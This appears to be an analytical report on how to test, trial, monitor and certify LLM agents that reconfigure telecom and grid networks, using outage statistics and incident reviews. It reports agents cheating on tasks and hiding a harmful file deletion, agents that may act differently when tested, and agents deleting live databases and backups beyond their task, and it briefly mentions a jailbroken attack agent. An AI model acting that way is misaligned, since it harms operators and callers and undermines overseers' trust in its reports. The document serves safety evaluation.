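| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

One of the scenarios resembles the standby-route error. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

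The differences are large enough to influence an operator's choice of model. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers the argument that such cheating is a warning for higher-stakes settings. The argument has some support from Anthropic research in August, mentioned by InternetUA, in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously.

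But nobody can convert these rates into a count of harmful network changes, because nobody knows how often network jobs allow a similar shortcut. A low average can also hide a bad case, as it did with the twin. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%, and the operator would need to know about that scenario if it resembled a storm.

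### How much weight to give a simulated result

The main argument for simulation is that it is the only safe way to test an agent on rare faults. Suppose an operator wants to show that, when several links are down, fewer than one in 1,000 of its agent's changes are harmful. It needs 3,000 changes in that state, none of them harmful. In the worked example, the live network is in that state only one day in fifty, so collecting them would take about two years, and any failures would affect real callers. The operator could not responsibly cut links on purpose to test the agent, because that could interrupt emergency calls. A digital twin could produce the same number of trials in a few days.

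Those who trust only the live network reply that a digital twin contains only the faults its builders thought of. The 1996 grid model drew on long experience, but it was wrong about the event it was supposed to rule out. An agent may also behave differently once its commands reach real equipment.

Each side is right about a different kind of result. A harmful change in a simulation is useful evidence even if the simulation is imperfect, provided the conditions could occur in the real network. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model said its surroundings were simulated. A clean result deserves less weight because it supports claims only about conditions in which the operator has compared the twin with the real network, and that support is weaker if the agent could tell it was in a test.

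Some simulated results still hold if the agent suspects it is being tested. Its suspicion doesn't affect tests of a pre-execution check written in ordinary code, and some of the agent's own mistakes would also occur on the live network. If the agent fills a standby route with traffic because its map doesn't show which link the route protects, it will do so whether or not it suspects a test.

An operator could respond by using the agent only in conditions where the digital twin has a good record, and handing control to engineers whenever several links fail. The agent would then run only where the evidence supports its use, but it would be unavailable when the operations centre most needs help, and the engineers taking over would have had less practice at the work.

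## Trials on live networks

A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody modelled, so an operator eventually has to try its agent on the real network. Bilal and colleagues describe a workflow in which every change is checked, rolled out in stages and given a rollback trigger. An operator can give the agent control in five stages. The stopping rules in the table are examples, and each operator would need to set its own before starting.

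| Stage | What the operator measures | When it stops | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Share of proposals that engineers judge harmful | Any proposal would have blocked emergency calls | Almost none, though the agent's queries can slow a busy device |
| Approval of each action | Proposals approved, edited and rejected, and the effects of those carried out | Engineers approve a harmful change | A bad change that looked right to the engineer |
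| Staged rollout | Dropped calls in the agent's cells and in comparison cells | The agent's cells do worse by a margin fixed beforehand | Lost service in those cells and their neighbours |
| Automatic rollback | Time from a bad change to its reversal | A reversal fails, or the agent needs too many | Calls lost before the reversal, and damage that old settings do not repair |
| Wider release | The same, plus the load on shared systems | Any earlier limit is exceeded | A failure that appears only at full size |

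### Before the agent acts alone

In shadow mode, the agent reads live alarms and records what it would do, while engineers do the actual work. If it makes 200 proposals a day for 30 days and reviewers find none harmful, the 3/n rule supports an upper limit of one harmful proposal in 2,000, provided the reviewers can recognise harmful proposals. But the trial doesn't show what effect the proposals would have had. Once an engineer has fixed the fault another way, the later steps of the agent's plan no longer apply, so shadow mode mainly tests the first decision in each job.

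When engineers start approving proposals, the operator can see real effects, but the results depend on both the agent and the engineers. Suppose ten proposals in 1,000 are harmful and engineers reject nine of them. One harmful change per 1,000 proposals reaches the network, and that rate would rise tenfold if the operator removed the approval step. The operator needs to record the nine rejected proposals as near misses because they show what the agent would have done alone.

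The operator also needs to know how well its engineers do without the agent. *Multi-agent LLM System Blueprint for Telecoms* (2025), from the network services industry association Mplify, describes a typical failed pilot. A team builds an impressive demonstration in weeks, then discovers that nobody measured a baseline, the agent retrieves outdated documents, and it hallucinates 30% of the time on live traffic. Six months later the operator quietly drops it. Mplify suggests that pilots aim for roughly 80% of the quality staff achieve by hand. That might be acceptable for an assistant that answers questions, but an agent that repaired cells at 80% of an engineer's quality would make the service worse.

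### Fifty cells for thirty days

Suppose an operator lets an agent adjust 50 of its 1,000 cells for 30 days. (A cell is the area served by one set of radio equipment at a base station.) Each cell carries 1,000 calls a day, of which 0.5% drop. The operator chooses the 50 cells at random and uses the other 950 for comparison, so that a holiday or a new phone model affects both groups. It also compares each cell's drop rate with its rate in the month before the trial, because a cell beside a tunnel will always drop more calls than one in an open field.

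Drop rates change from month to month even without an agent. If the standard deviation of these changes across cells is 0.1 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

0.1 × √(1/50 + 1/950) ≈ 0.0145 percentage points

With the usual 5% significance test, the operator has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.04 percentage points. An increase of that size would take the drop rate from 0.5% to 0.54% and add about 600 dropped calls in the month. The operator could easily miss a smaller increase. If the agent then took over all 1,000 cells, an increase of 0.04 points would mean 12,000 extra dropped calls a month.

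Calls in the same cell share the same interference and local faults, so they are not independent. Treating all 1.5 million calls as if they were would make the smallest detectable change look too small, at less than 0.02 points.

The comparison can also mislead if the agent pushes difficult calls into neighbouring cells, because its own cells then look better and the comparison cells look worse. The operator should count the neighbouring cells separately and compare the agent's cells with more distant ones.

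If the operator checked the results every day with the same 5% test, it would have more than a one-in-four chance of finding a false difference, in either direction, at some point in the 30 days. It can avoid this by saving the full comparison for the last day and stopping earlier only for a much larger rise.

The trial provides very little evidence about rare outages. Running 50 cells for 30 days is as much operation as running the whole network for a day and a half. Suppose the agent would cause one major outage a year if it ran all 1,000 cells, and its risk is proportional to the number of cells it controls. The trial then has a 0.4% chance of including an outage. Even if an agent with 50 cells were just as dangerous as one with 1,000, it would have a 92% chance of causing no outage during the month. Supporting a limit of one outage a year would take three years without an outage on the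 whole network, or 60 years on 50 cells.

Some outages cannot happen in a small trial. If an agent makes the same bad change to 1,000 cells at once, the affected phones can overload the core network when they all try to reconnect, but the core could probably cope with the phones from 50 cells.

### Undoing a change

An operator needs a record of the earlier settings to reverse a change quickly. Versioned configuration keeps every version of the network's settings in a repository. Software continually compares the running network with the current version and corrects any difference, so engineers can undo a change by making the previous version current again.

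*AICOM* (Veronese, Zhang and colleagues) describes a system of this kind that researchers at Orange and Université Paris-Saclay built for a 5G core. They ran it on a laboratory testbed with an open-source core, not on Orange's live network. In one test, the agent had to update the settings for an external data network consistently across several core functions. Without instructions, an agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash failed in all 100 runs and configured only 44% of the functions on average. With written instructions, it succeeded in all 100. Conventional automation also succeeded every time, taking 58 seconds compared with the agent's 81.

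The failed runs show why an operator should restore a complete version rather than individual settings. An agent that stops halfway leaves some functions on the new settings and others on the old ones.

In a second test, three models had to turn requests for a new network slice into configuration files. The researchers worded the requests in ten styles, from short and clear to rambling, and stored the files without applying them to a running core.

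| Model | Correct | Asked for more information | Wrong operation or wrong files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 96.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3 7B | 67.3% | 3.3% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.3% | 30.2% | 3.5% |

Llama and Gemini succeeded about equally often, but when they failed, Llama usually produced a bad configuration, while Gemini usually asked a question instead. Veronese and colleagues note that an operator would rather have no action than a wrong one. An operator running a trial should therefore count the two kinds of failure separately.

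Veronese and colleagues call their recovery mechanisms robust, but they do not report how many rollbacks there were or how long one takes. New settings took about 70 seconds to get from the repository to the running core, so a rollback would probably take at least that long. The team says the system needs stricter and more realistic tests before real use.

Automatic rollback also depends on detecting that a change was bad. In the 50-cell trial, a cell might handle 20 calls in a busy quarter of an hour and drop one call in every ten such periods. If the software reversed a change after a single dropped call, about five of the 50 cells would trigger it by chance every quarter of an hour. If it waited for three dropped calls in one period, false alarms would occur about once every three days, assuming ten busy hours a day. But a cell whose drop rate had risen tenfold, to 5%, would go unnoticed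 for about three busy hours on average. Mplify advises operators to be able to roll back within minutes, but that helps only once they have detected the problem. A sudden loss of all traffic in a cell can be detected much faster, but only the worst failures cause one.

Restoring the old settings may not restore the service either. Veronese and colleagues mention a 2022 outage in Japan in which the operator KDDI reversed the faulty change within about 15 minutes. But phones trying to reconnect had overloaded other systems, and the disruption lasted 86 hours.

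### Widening the release

After a successful trial, the operator might extend the agent's control to 200 cells and later to all 1,000. NGMN Alliance's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a guide from a group of mobile operators, recommends that agents test candidate actions in a simulator or controlled environment before applying them across a wider radio area. It also gives "no KPI degradation" as an example of what operators need to trust an agent. (KPIs, or key performance indicators, include the drop rate.) A trial can show only that any degradation is probably below some limit. With 200 cells, the smallest change the operator could reliably detect would fall from 0.04 to about 0.02 points.

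The operator would also have to measure spare capacity, or an agent that fills standby routes could pass all five stages.

### What operators have published

Operators have begun to report results from live networks, but none of the reports below gives figures for near misses, rollbacks or harmful actions per thousand changes. Most of the figures they do give are the companies' own measurements of time saved.

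Few operators would let an LLM agent configure a production network directly, according to *NetConfArena*, but Deutsche Telekom does so for one narrow job. Its RAN Guardian agent, which went live in Germany in November 2025, prepares mobile sites for public events. In its first month, the agent triggered more than 100 corrective actions by itself at Christmas markets, according to Geelen (2026) in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*. During the February Carnival season, it checked 611 sites that served about 130 events and adjusted the only five that reached peak load.

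These counts don't show whether the adjustments helped, because Deutsche Telekom gives no comparison with similar sites that the agent left alone. Even if all of the first 100 actions were harmless, the true rate of harmful actions could be as high as 3%. The reported time savings also differ, though they may describe different jobs. In November, Geelen wrote that work that had taken roughly an hour now took a few minutes. According to the later announcement, the time needed to manage major events fell from hours to around a minute.

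Verizon is also letting agents act on its network in a pilot. Its *Architecting autonomy* describes agents that run around the clock, change configurations, reset equipment and open a ticket when they need a person. The company says they resolve problems in under two minutes but doesn't say how many they have resolved or how often a fix failed. Blackman (2026), in *Where the agentic world kicks in*, describes Verizon as moving from scripted automation toward agents whose goals and limits it keeps under its control.

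Verizon's automation made more than 70 million configuration changes in a year, but according to Fierce Network's *Verizon*, technology chief Yago Tenorio said that these were made by rule-based scripts with "no tokens in the loop", rather than by LLM agents. A demonstration that repaired a Manhattan outage in 90 seconds was a simulation. The 70 million changes could still provide a valuable baseline if Verizon published how many it had to reverse. A limit of one harmful change in 100,000 would be loose for such a large operator, since it would allow 700 harmful changes in 70 million.

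HKT, a Hong Kong operator, reports better service for its most valued customers. TM Forum's *An LLM-based AI agent to assist with smart deployments across business operations* covers a joint project with China Telecom and says that HKT's issue handling became 85% more efficient and that its bad-experience indicator fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. Both figures are hard to interpret. For example, "85% more efficient" could mean that an issue that used to take 100 minutes now takes 15, or that staff handle 85% more issues per hour, which would cut the time to 54 minutes. TM Forum says processing times fell from hours to minutes, which fits the first reading better.

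The fall in bad experiences could be due to chance, depending on how many customers HKT measured. Among 200 customers, it would mean a drop from roughly five bad experiences to three, which could easily be chance. A drop from 270 to 130 among 10,000 customers would be much harder to explain that way. Even the larger drop would not show that the agent caused the improvement, because TM Forum describes no comparison group. TM Forum also doesn't say whether HKT's agent acts without approval. China Telecom's figures in the same report are mostly expectations, such as automating 75% of incident handling in its cloud network.

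Some companies use agents only to diagnose faults or advise staff. Wang and colleagues cite BiAn, an agent at Alibaba Cloud that located the faulty device with 95.5% accuracy, making about 16 errors in 357 incidents. This result measures diagnosis, not the safety of repairs. Large providers handle more than 200 incidents a week by hand, so the same error rate would send engineers to the wrong device about nine times a week.

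The examples from power grids are also advisory. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes agents that OATI, a software supplier, built with CAISO, which runs most of California's grid. The agents write nightly reports on equipment outages, answer questions about procedures and warn of reliability problems. Some start automatically when an event occurs, but the functions OATI lists are analysis, monitoring and advice, not switching lines. Latitude Media reports that the pilot system finds the relevant paragraphs in hundreds of procedure documents for a person who has 200 outages to evaluate. Argonne National Laboratory presents its research system GridMind as a "reasoning co-pilot" for grid operators.

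### How much autonomy operators say they allow

*AIOps Network Operator Survey* (Brown, 2025) gives the most direct evidence on this question. The research firm Heavy Reading surveyed 84 people at network operators in July and August 2025 for Amdocs and RADCOM, two software suppliers that helped write the questions. Among respondents, 47% said their network assurance (monitoring service and dealing with problems) ran autonomously for specific uses with minimal oversight. Another 11%, or about nine people, said it ran without human involvement. The margin of error on the 47% is about 11 points. The question covered all kinds of automation, so many respondents may have had ordinary scripts in mind.

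Brown also reports that 64% of respondents were either unlikely to deploy closed-loop automation or planned to do so in two to three years, and takes this as a sign of immaturity. But in the same survey, 33% to 36% expected to have agents for closed-loop work and similar complex tasks within a year, and another 39% to 42% within two years. So the 64% seems to include many who planned to deploy such agents fairly soon. To build trust, 58% were increasing automation gradually under human supervision, with digital twins for monitoring, and 55% were simulating AI-triggered changes before making them.

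In a more recent survey, 57.5% of 260 respondents thought the industry had not properly addressed the complexities of agentic AI in telecoms networks, according to a sponsored report, *Telcos optimistic about AI revenue potential but urge agentic AI caution* (Le Maistre, 2026). TelecomTV's *AI offers telcos a sizeable new revenue stream* reports that only 26% of respondents, or about 67 people, worked for operators or service providers, while 52% worked for suppliers or system integrators.

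NVIDIA, a major supplier of AI chips, surveyed the largest sample, more than 1,000 telecoms professionals. Its *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom* (2026) reports that 88% of organisations placed themselves between Levels 1 and 3 on TM Forum's scale. That range includes both an engineer starting a script and software that changes routes by itself within one domain. An assessor would learn more by asking each operator which actions an agent may take without approval, such as restarting a router, moving traffic or changing the functions that set up emergency calls.

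## The record of outages and agent incidents

Operators publish little about their agents' mistakes, but reviews of major outages describe engineers' mistakes in detail. These reviews provide a baseline for judging an agent, because engineers have been changing networks for decades and sometimes break them.

### Two ordinary changes

On 8 July 2022, engineers at the Canadian operator Rogers were carrying out the sixth of seven phases of a core network upgrade. To tidy up the configuration of some routers, they deleted a filter that limited how much routing information those routers passed on. The core routers received more than they could process and crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost mobile, home phone or internet service, and calls to 9-1-1 failed. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review, puts the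 outage at about 26 hours, with services returning gradually.

The core routers had no limit on how much routing information they would accept, and such a limit could have prevented the crash. Rogers had initially rated the whole upgrade as high risk, but its risk-scoring algorithm lowered the rating for the sixth phase to low because the earlier phases had gone well. As a result, the engineers did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from senior staff.

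Success in the first five phases was poor evidence about the sixth, which removed a different safeguard. An operator could make the same mistake by treating an agent's thousands of harmless reroutes as evidence that the agent can safely edit filters.

Rogers was slow to recover because its engineers' remote access to the routers depended on the core network that had failed, and they relied on Rogers' own phone and internet service to talk to each other. They needed about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because Rogers had made several changes that night and nobody knew which one to reverse. An agent that makes 200 changes a day would give engineers many more to check.

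Optus, Australia's second-largest operator, had a smaller but deadlier outage on 18 September 2025, which began with a routine firewall upgrade at about 12:30 a.m. According to RNZ's (2025) report on an independent review by the executive Kerry Schott, Optus gave its contractor Nokia incorrect instructions, and Nokia chose and approved a method that shut down key equipment without redirecting the calls. Ordinary calls still went through by another route, but emergency calls to 000 did not.

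Information Age reports that about 75% of more than 600 emergency calls, or roughly 450, failed over nearly 14 hours. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) links two deaths to calls that did not connect. Optus, like Rogers, had rated the change as low risk, according to TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society.

Optus lacked an alarm for failed emergency calls. iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage* quotes the chief executive as saying that the network's measurements looked normal after the change and that Optus did not specifically monitor emergency calls. The Edge Singapore reports that customers phoned Optus call centres early in the day about the problem, but senior teams did not notice it for more than 13 hours. If automatic test calls had failed at the same 75% rate as real emergency calls, making one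 every minute would have had a 98% chance of producing at least one failure within three minutes.

An average drop rate would also not have revealed the problem. The 50-cell trial described earlier could reliably detect an increase of about 600 dropped calls in a month, and Optus lost fewer emergency calls than that. An operator testing an agent therefore needs to count emergency calls separately.

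### What usually breaks a European network

European telecom operators report their largest incidents to national authorities, which send summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) sorts the 188 incidents from 2024 by root cause. A user hour is one user without service for one hour.

| Root cause | Incidents | Share of incidents | User hours lost |
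|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 | 60% | 548 million |
| Human errors | 35 | 19% | 402 million |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 13% | 605 million |
| Malicious actions | 15 | 8% | 184 million |

The 19% probably understates people's role. Faulty software changes and updates caused the loss of 524 million user hours, about 30% of the total and more than any other technical cause. Authorities counted 341 million of those under human errors and 183 million under system failures. They can put a bad update in either category, depending on whether they blame the software or the person who released it. They would face the same choice if an agent made a bad change.

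A single outage can also be comparable in scale to a year of smaller ones. If all 12 million Rogers customers had been without service for the full 26 hours, they would have lost about 312 million user hours, more than three-quarters of the total lost to all reported human errors in Europe in 2024.

### Agents that damaged a running service

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an operator's own AI agent causing an outage at a telephone network, power grid or water utility. The documented cases come from software and internet companies.

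People have used AI to attack infrastructure operators, which is a different problem. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) describes hackers who used commercial models against the water utility in Monterrey. They broke into its office systems and tried to reach its operational technology. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a similar attack on a telecommunications company.

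The best-known accident involved Kiro, an Amazon coding agent. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let Kiro make changes to a system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by GeekWire.

Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the event affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption.

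Both accounts could be true. Someone may have given the agent too many permissions, and the agent may then have used them for a drastic repair. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment too, but how often an engineer would choose to is more important. The Decoder quotes Amazon as having seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but the company gave no figures. After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access.

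A later incident at Amazon shows that an agent without write access can contribute to an outage. In March 2026, Amazon said that one of several recent outages on its shopping site involved an engineer who followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

The next case, in April, was far worse for the company involved, PocketOS, which runs software for rental businesses. It was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours. The OECD uses AI to write these summaries, so the details deserve some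 caution.

In July, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for the test database. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that backups saved only part of the data, and describes the case as a lesson in the risks of unlimited permissions.

### Which check would have helped

The table considers four checks for each case. The public accounts are short, so some of the answers are tentative.

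| Case | Permission limit | Cap on the size of a change | Approval | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers | No, the engineers needed this access | Yes, as a limit on the routing data each router accepts | Perhaps, if it had required a laboratory test | Only partly, because engineers could not reach the routers |
| Optus | No, the upgrade needed this access | Perhaps, by upgrading a small part first | No, Nokia approved the wrong method | Yes, if an alarm had triggered it |
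| Kiro | Yes | Yes, by blocking the deletion of a whole environment | Probably | Unclear, but recovery reportedly took 13 hours |
| Amazon's shopping site | No, an engineer acted on the advice | Yes, by containing the error | No, the engineer had already accepted the advice | Unclear |
| PocketOS | Yes | Yes | Probably | No, the agent had deleted the backups |
| July database | Yes, with separate access for test and live systems | Yes | Perhaps, if the reviewer had noticed which database it was | Only partly |

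A permission limit would have prevented all three cases in which an agent reportedly deleted something, but neither of the telecommunications outages. A coding agent can usually work without permission to delete a live database, but a network agent needs permission to change routes and filters. Dangerous network changes use the same commands as useful ones, so permission limits cannot replace a pre-execution check.

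An agent must not be able to damage anything that rollback depends on. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database, and Rogers lost the connection its engineers needed to undo the change. An operator should therefore keep old configurations where the agent cannot delete them, and be able to reach its routers without using the network the agent controls.

### What incident records leave out

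Incident records count failures but not successful changes. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved (the match with ENISA's 188 incidents is a coincidence). Cyera sells security products for AI, so it has an interest in finding many cases. Even if every case is genuine, 188 accidents would be a good record over a billion actions but a terrible one over 100,000, and nobody has published the total number of actions.

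In Europe, faulty changes and updates caused 29 major incidents in 2024. The number of changes operators made that year is unknown, so the human failure rate per change cannot be calculated and compared with an agent's.

The lack of public cases at infrastructure operators is also weak evidence that their agents are safe, because so few agents act alone. Even Deutsche Telekom keeps human approval for critical changes, according to *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026). If 20 operators had each let an agent make 1,000 changes without causing an outage, the 3/n rule would support an upper limit on the outage rate of about one in 6,700 changes, and only if every outage became public with its true cause.

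Small failures rarely reach the official record because operators have to report only significant incidents, and hidden failures are even less likely to reach it. ENISA has one category for incidents that reduce redundancy, such as the loss of one of two backup cables, and another for near misses. In 2024 it recorded two incidents in the redundancy category and one near miss. If an agent filled a standby route with traffic, the incident would belong in the redundancy category, but somebody would have to notice it before another link failed.

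National differences in reporting make the totals harder to interpret. In CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026), Otmar Lendl of Austria's computer emergency team suspects that a small country with low reporting thresholds could outweigh larger ones. He also notes that malicious actions suddenly overtook system failures in ENISA's data for all sectors in 2025. ENISA did not explain whether attacks had increased or reporting had changed. Lendl considers the statistics unfit for making decisions.

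The public data also contain obvious errors. ENISA's database gives the 34 minor incidents of 2019 a total duration of 8.3 million hours, an average of almost 28 years each. Researchers would have to clean the data before using average durations to compare agents with people.

None of the main fields in that database records whether AI was involved. In the United States, the FCC treats outage reports as confidential, and its cause categories, such as software design and procedural error, predate LLM agents. Ofcom publishes summaries of British incidents by broad cause. The public therefore could not count agent-caused outages in either country, whatever information the reporting forms require. The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents should eventually reveal some cases, but only for high-risk systems and not before December 2027.

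A useful incident report form would record whether an agent proposed or carried out the change, which model and permissions it had, and which checks the change had passed. Regulators could separately ask each operator how many changes its agents made in a year and how many it had to reverse. With those totals, they could calculate a failure rate instead of only listing accidents.

Better forms would not settle every dispute about causes, as the Kiro case shows. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) classes it as an AI incident and refers to at least two AWS outages. Amazon attributes the December event to user error and denies that the second one affected AWS. A spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. A researcher would therefore count two AI-caused outages at AWS by the OECD's account and none by Amazon's.

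People can also blame AI for outages without evidence. In November 2026, failures disrupted American flights, banks and Microsoft's email service within a few days. Edwards reports in *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, suggested AI might be responsible. EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026) reports that the aviation authority's problem came from unstable legacy equipment and that officials had no evidence the failures were connected. But Nissen points out in *Is it AI?* (2026) that the companies had released so few details that consumers had little basis for judging the cause.

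### Whether beating human error is enough

The Finnish operator Elisa says that AI automation has cut its network incidents by more than 80% (Tomás, 2026, *Elisa says AI automation has cut network incidents by over 80%*). Supporters of automation can use this figure to argue that an agent does not have to be perfect, only better than the engineers it replaces. But the figure is the company's own, "AI automation" can include much more than LLM agents, and a count of incidents does not show whether the remaining ones were larger.

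Many human errors look preventable. McCoy's *Blaming AI for Outages Overlooks the People Who Restore Service* cites a 2025 analysis by the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres. Nearly 40% of the organisations surveyed had suffered a major outage from human error in the previous three years. In 85% of those outages, staff had ignored a procedure or followed a flawed one.

An agent could reduce the number of ignored procedures, since it does not get tired or skip steps to go home early, although it can skip them for other reasons. But it might make flawed procedures more dangerous. McCoy notes that an experienced employee may have quietly corrected the same omission for years, so everyone else believes the written instructions work. Amazon's outdated wiki shows what can happen when an AI tool relies on such instructions. The 85% figure includes both ignored and flawed procedures, so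 it does not show how many outages an agent would prevent.

The comparison also depends on how many changes the agent makes. Suppose engineers make 20,000 changes a year and one in 10,000 causes an outage, for a total of two outages. An agent with half that error rate would cause ten outages if it made 200,000 changes. The extra changes might be worth making if they prevented other outages, but the lower error rate alone would not justify them.

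The size of the worst failure matters even more. If agents halved the user hours lost to human error in Europe from the 2024 level, they would save about 200 million user hours a year. One additional outage as large as Rogers' every 18 months would cancel that benefit. A trial would be very unlikely to include such an outage, so an agent could outperform engineers on every measure in the trial and still make the network worse over a decade.

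The main argument against using human error as the standard is that agents may fail together. Two engineers at rival companies seldom make the same mistake on the same night. If both companies use agents built on the same model, an unusual storm or a faulty update from the supplier could lead both agents to make the same bad change. Emergency calls that would normally switch to the rival's network might then fail because that network was down too. Outage records from networks run by people contain little evidence about this risk.

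People's mistakes can spread widely too. Rogers' engineers disabled a national network by deleting one kind of filter, and people wrote the faulty software that brought down AT&T's switches in 1990. Correlated failure is therefore a reason to limit what any single change can do, whoever makes it. For agents, regulators would also need to know which operators depend on the same model, because an operator can't learn which model its rivals use by testing its own agent.

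For routine reroutes, requiring an agent to have a lower error rate than human engineers is reasonable if the operator can measure both rates, cap the size of each change and undo it quickly. That standard is too weak for the functions that carry emergency calls. A single failure there can kill people, and failures are so rare that neither engineers nor agents have a long enough record for a fair comparison.

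## Audits and certificates, and what happens when the model changes

A certificate for an AI agent can attest that a company manages its AI properly, that a product passed a fixed set of tests, or that a particular deployment is safe enough. An operator that wants to give an agent write access needs evidence about the deployment, but the main schemes available in 2026 certify companies and products.

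### What existing certificates attest

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, applies to companies. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, an accredited body first reviews the documents and design of the company's management system, then examines how well the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. An auditor might confirm that somebody reviews each agent's failures, but would not send the agent an alarm to test its response. A company with excellent procedures can therefore still have a dangerous agent, though it will probably discover the problem sooner than a company with poor ones.

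The O-RAN Alliance has certificates and badges for radio products. A certificate covers one product's interfaces, an interoperability badge covers a connected pair, and an end-to-end badge covers a whole system. The alliance promotes them on its web page, *O-RAN Certification and Badging Program*, as a way to "test once and deploy many", but its *Overview of Open Testing and Integration Centre (OTIC) and O-RAN Certification* (2023) warns that they do not replace an operator's own tests before deployment. Operators that belong to the alliance can ask for the test reports, but anyone else needs permission from the laboratory and every vendor involved. The public can therefore see that a product has a badge but not how well it did in the tests.

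TM Forum's autonomy certificates measure how much of the work a network does without people, so they attest none of the three things.

AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closest to a certificate for agents. The security executive Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that it has more than 50 controls in six areas, including safety, security and reliability. An outside auditor examines the company being certified once a year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, the tests include over 5,000 adversarial scenarios. If an agent passed 5,000 independent scenarios without a failure, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit on its failure rate of about one in 1,700, but only for the kinds of attack tested.

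Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. A vendor could get a read-only assistant certified and then sell an operator a version with write access.

All these certificates rely on occasional examinations. ETSI has been working on continuous auditing, in which software repeatedly collects measurements from a running system and compares them with the requirements. This suits a network that changes daily, but it can only track properties that someone has worked out how to measure.

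### Certifying more than one acceptable behaviour

An LLM application can often do a job acceptably in several ways, so an examiner cannot write down one expected answer. In *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2026) therefore certify an application for one property at a time, such as robustness, and define the property by the behaviours compatible with it. A certification authority maps out those behaviours and the tests for each. An accredited laboratory runs the tests, and the authority signs the certificate.

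The laboratory can collect evidence on how the developer trained the model, how somebody adapted it to the task, how it responds to prompts, and what its output does when another system uses it. The authority's map is a hypergraph, which works like a flow chart in which one arrow can connect several boxes. In one example, the application writes files that tell computers how to run a service, and the laboratory asks for a service that stays available. A file can pass whether it specifies several fixed copies of the service or a load balancer that adds copies as needed. For fixed copies, the laboratory checks how traffic reaches them, and for a load balancer, it checks the minimum and maximum number of copies.

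The procedure has five steps:

1. The laboratory runs a starting test and records the result.
2. The result determines which test comes next. Some tests have to wait until several earlier ones are complete.
3. If a test yields no usable evidence, the laboratory abandons that branch and tries another.
4. It removes the tests that contributed nothing and looks for a complete path from the starting tests to the overall verdict.
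5. If it finds one, the authority issues a signed certificate that contains both the original map and the evidence.

For the congested link, the map might have one branch for rerouting traffic, one for slowing low-priority video and one for calling an engineer. The rerouting branch would include a test of spare capacity. But a single complete path is enough for a certificate, so an agent could qualify by handling video well even if its reroutes were dangerous. An authority certifying a network agent would have to require the agent to complete every branch it might take in service.

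The experiments are similarly lenient. In one, an application had to write secure deployment files and passed if one file in ten attempts was secure. With one of the four prompts, CodeLlama 70B passed even though only 10% of its files were secure. Bena and colleagues note of a similar rule in another test that developers often generate several answers and keep the best. That works if something reliably picks the good answer, but a network agent usually acts on the answer it gives.

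Another experiment tested whether the order of a list affected an application's choices. The application had to pick the most relevant security checks from a list of up to 100. The researchers shuffled the list, asked again, and calculated

order bias = 1 − (choices that appear in both answers ÷ number of choices)

The average bias ranged from 0.52 for Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) to 0.76 for DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion). On lists of 50 or more, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.85, close to the roughly 0.88 that random choices would produce. The laboratory tested each order only once, so some of the measured bias may be the model's ordinary randomness. A network agent has the same weakness if its choice of route depends on which alarm comes first in the log.

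The authority decides how much bias is acceptable. In the paper's example, an application built on Mistral receives a certificate for resilience to order bias. The certificate records a bias of 0.64, so anyone relying on such a certificate needs to read the figure as well as the title.

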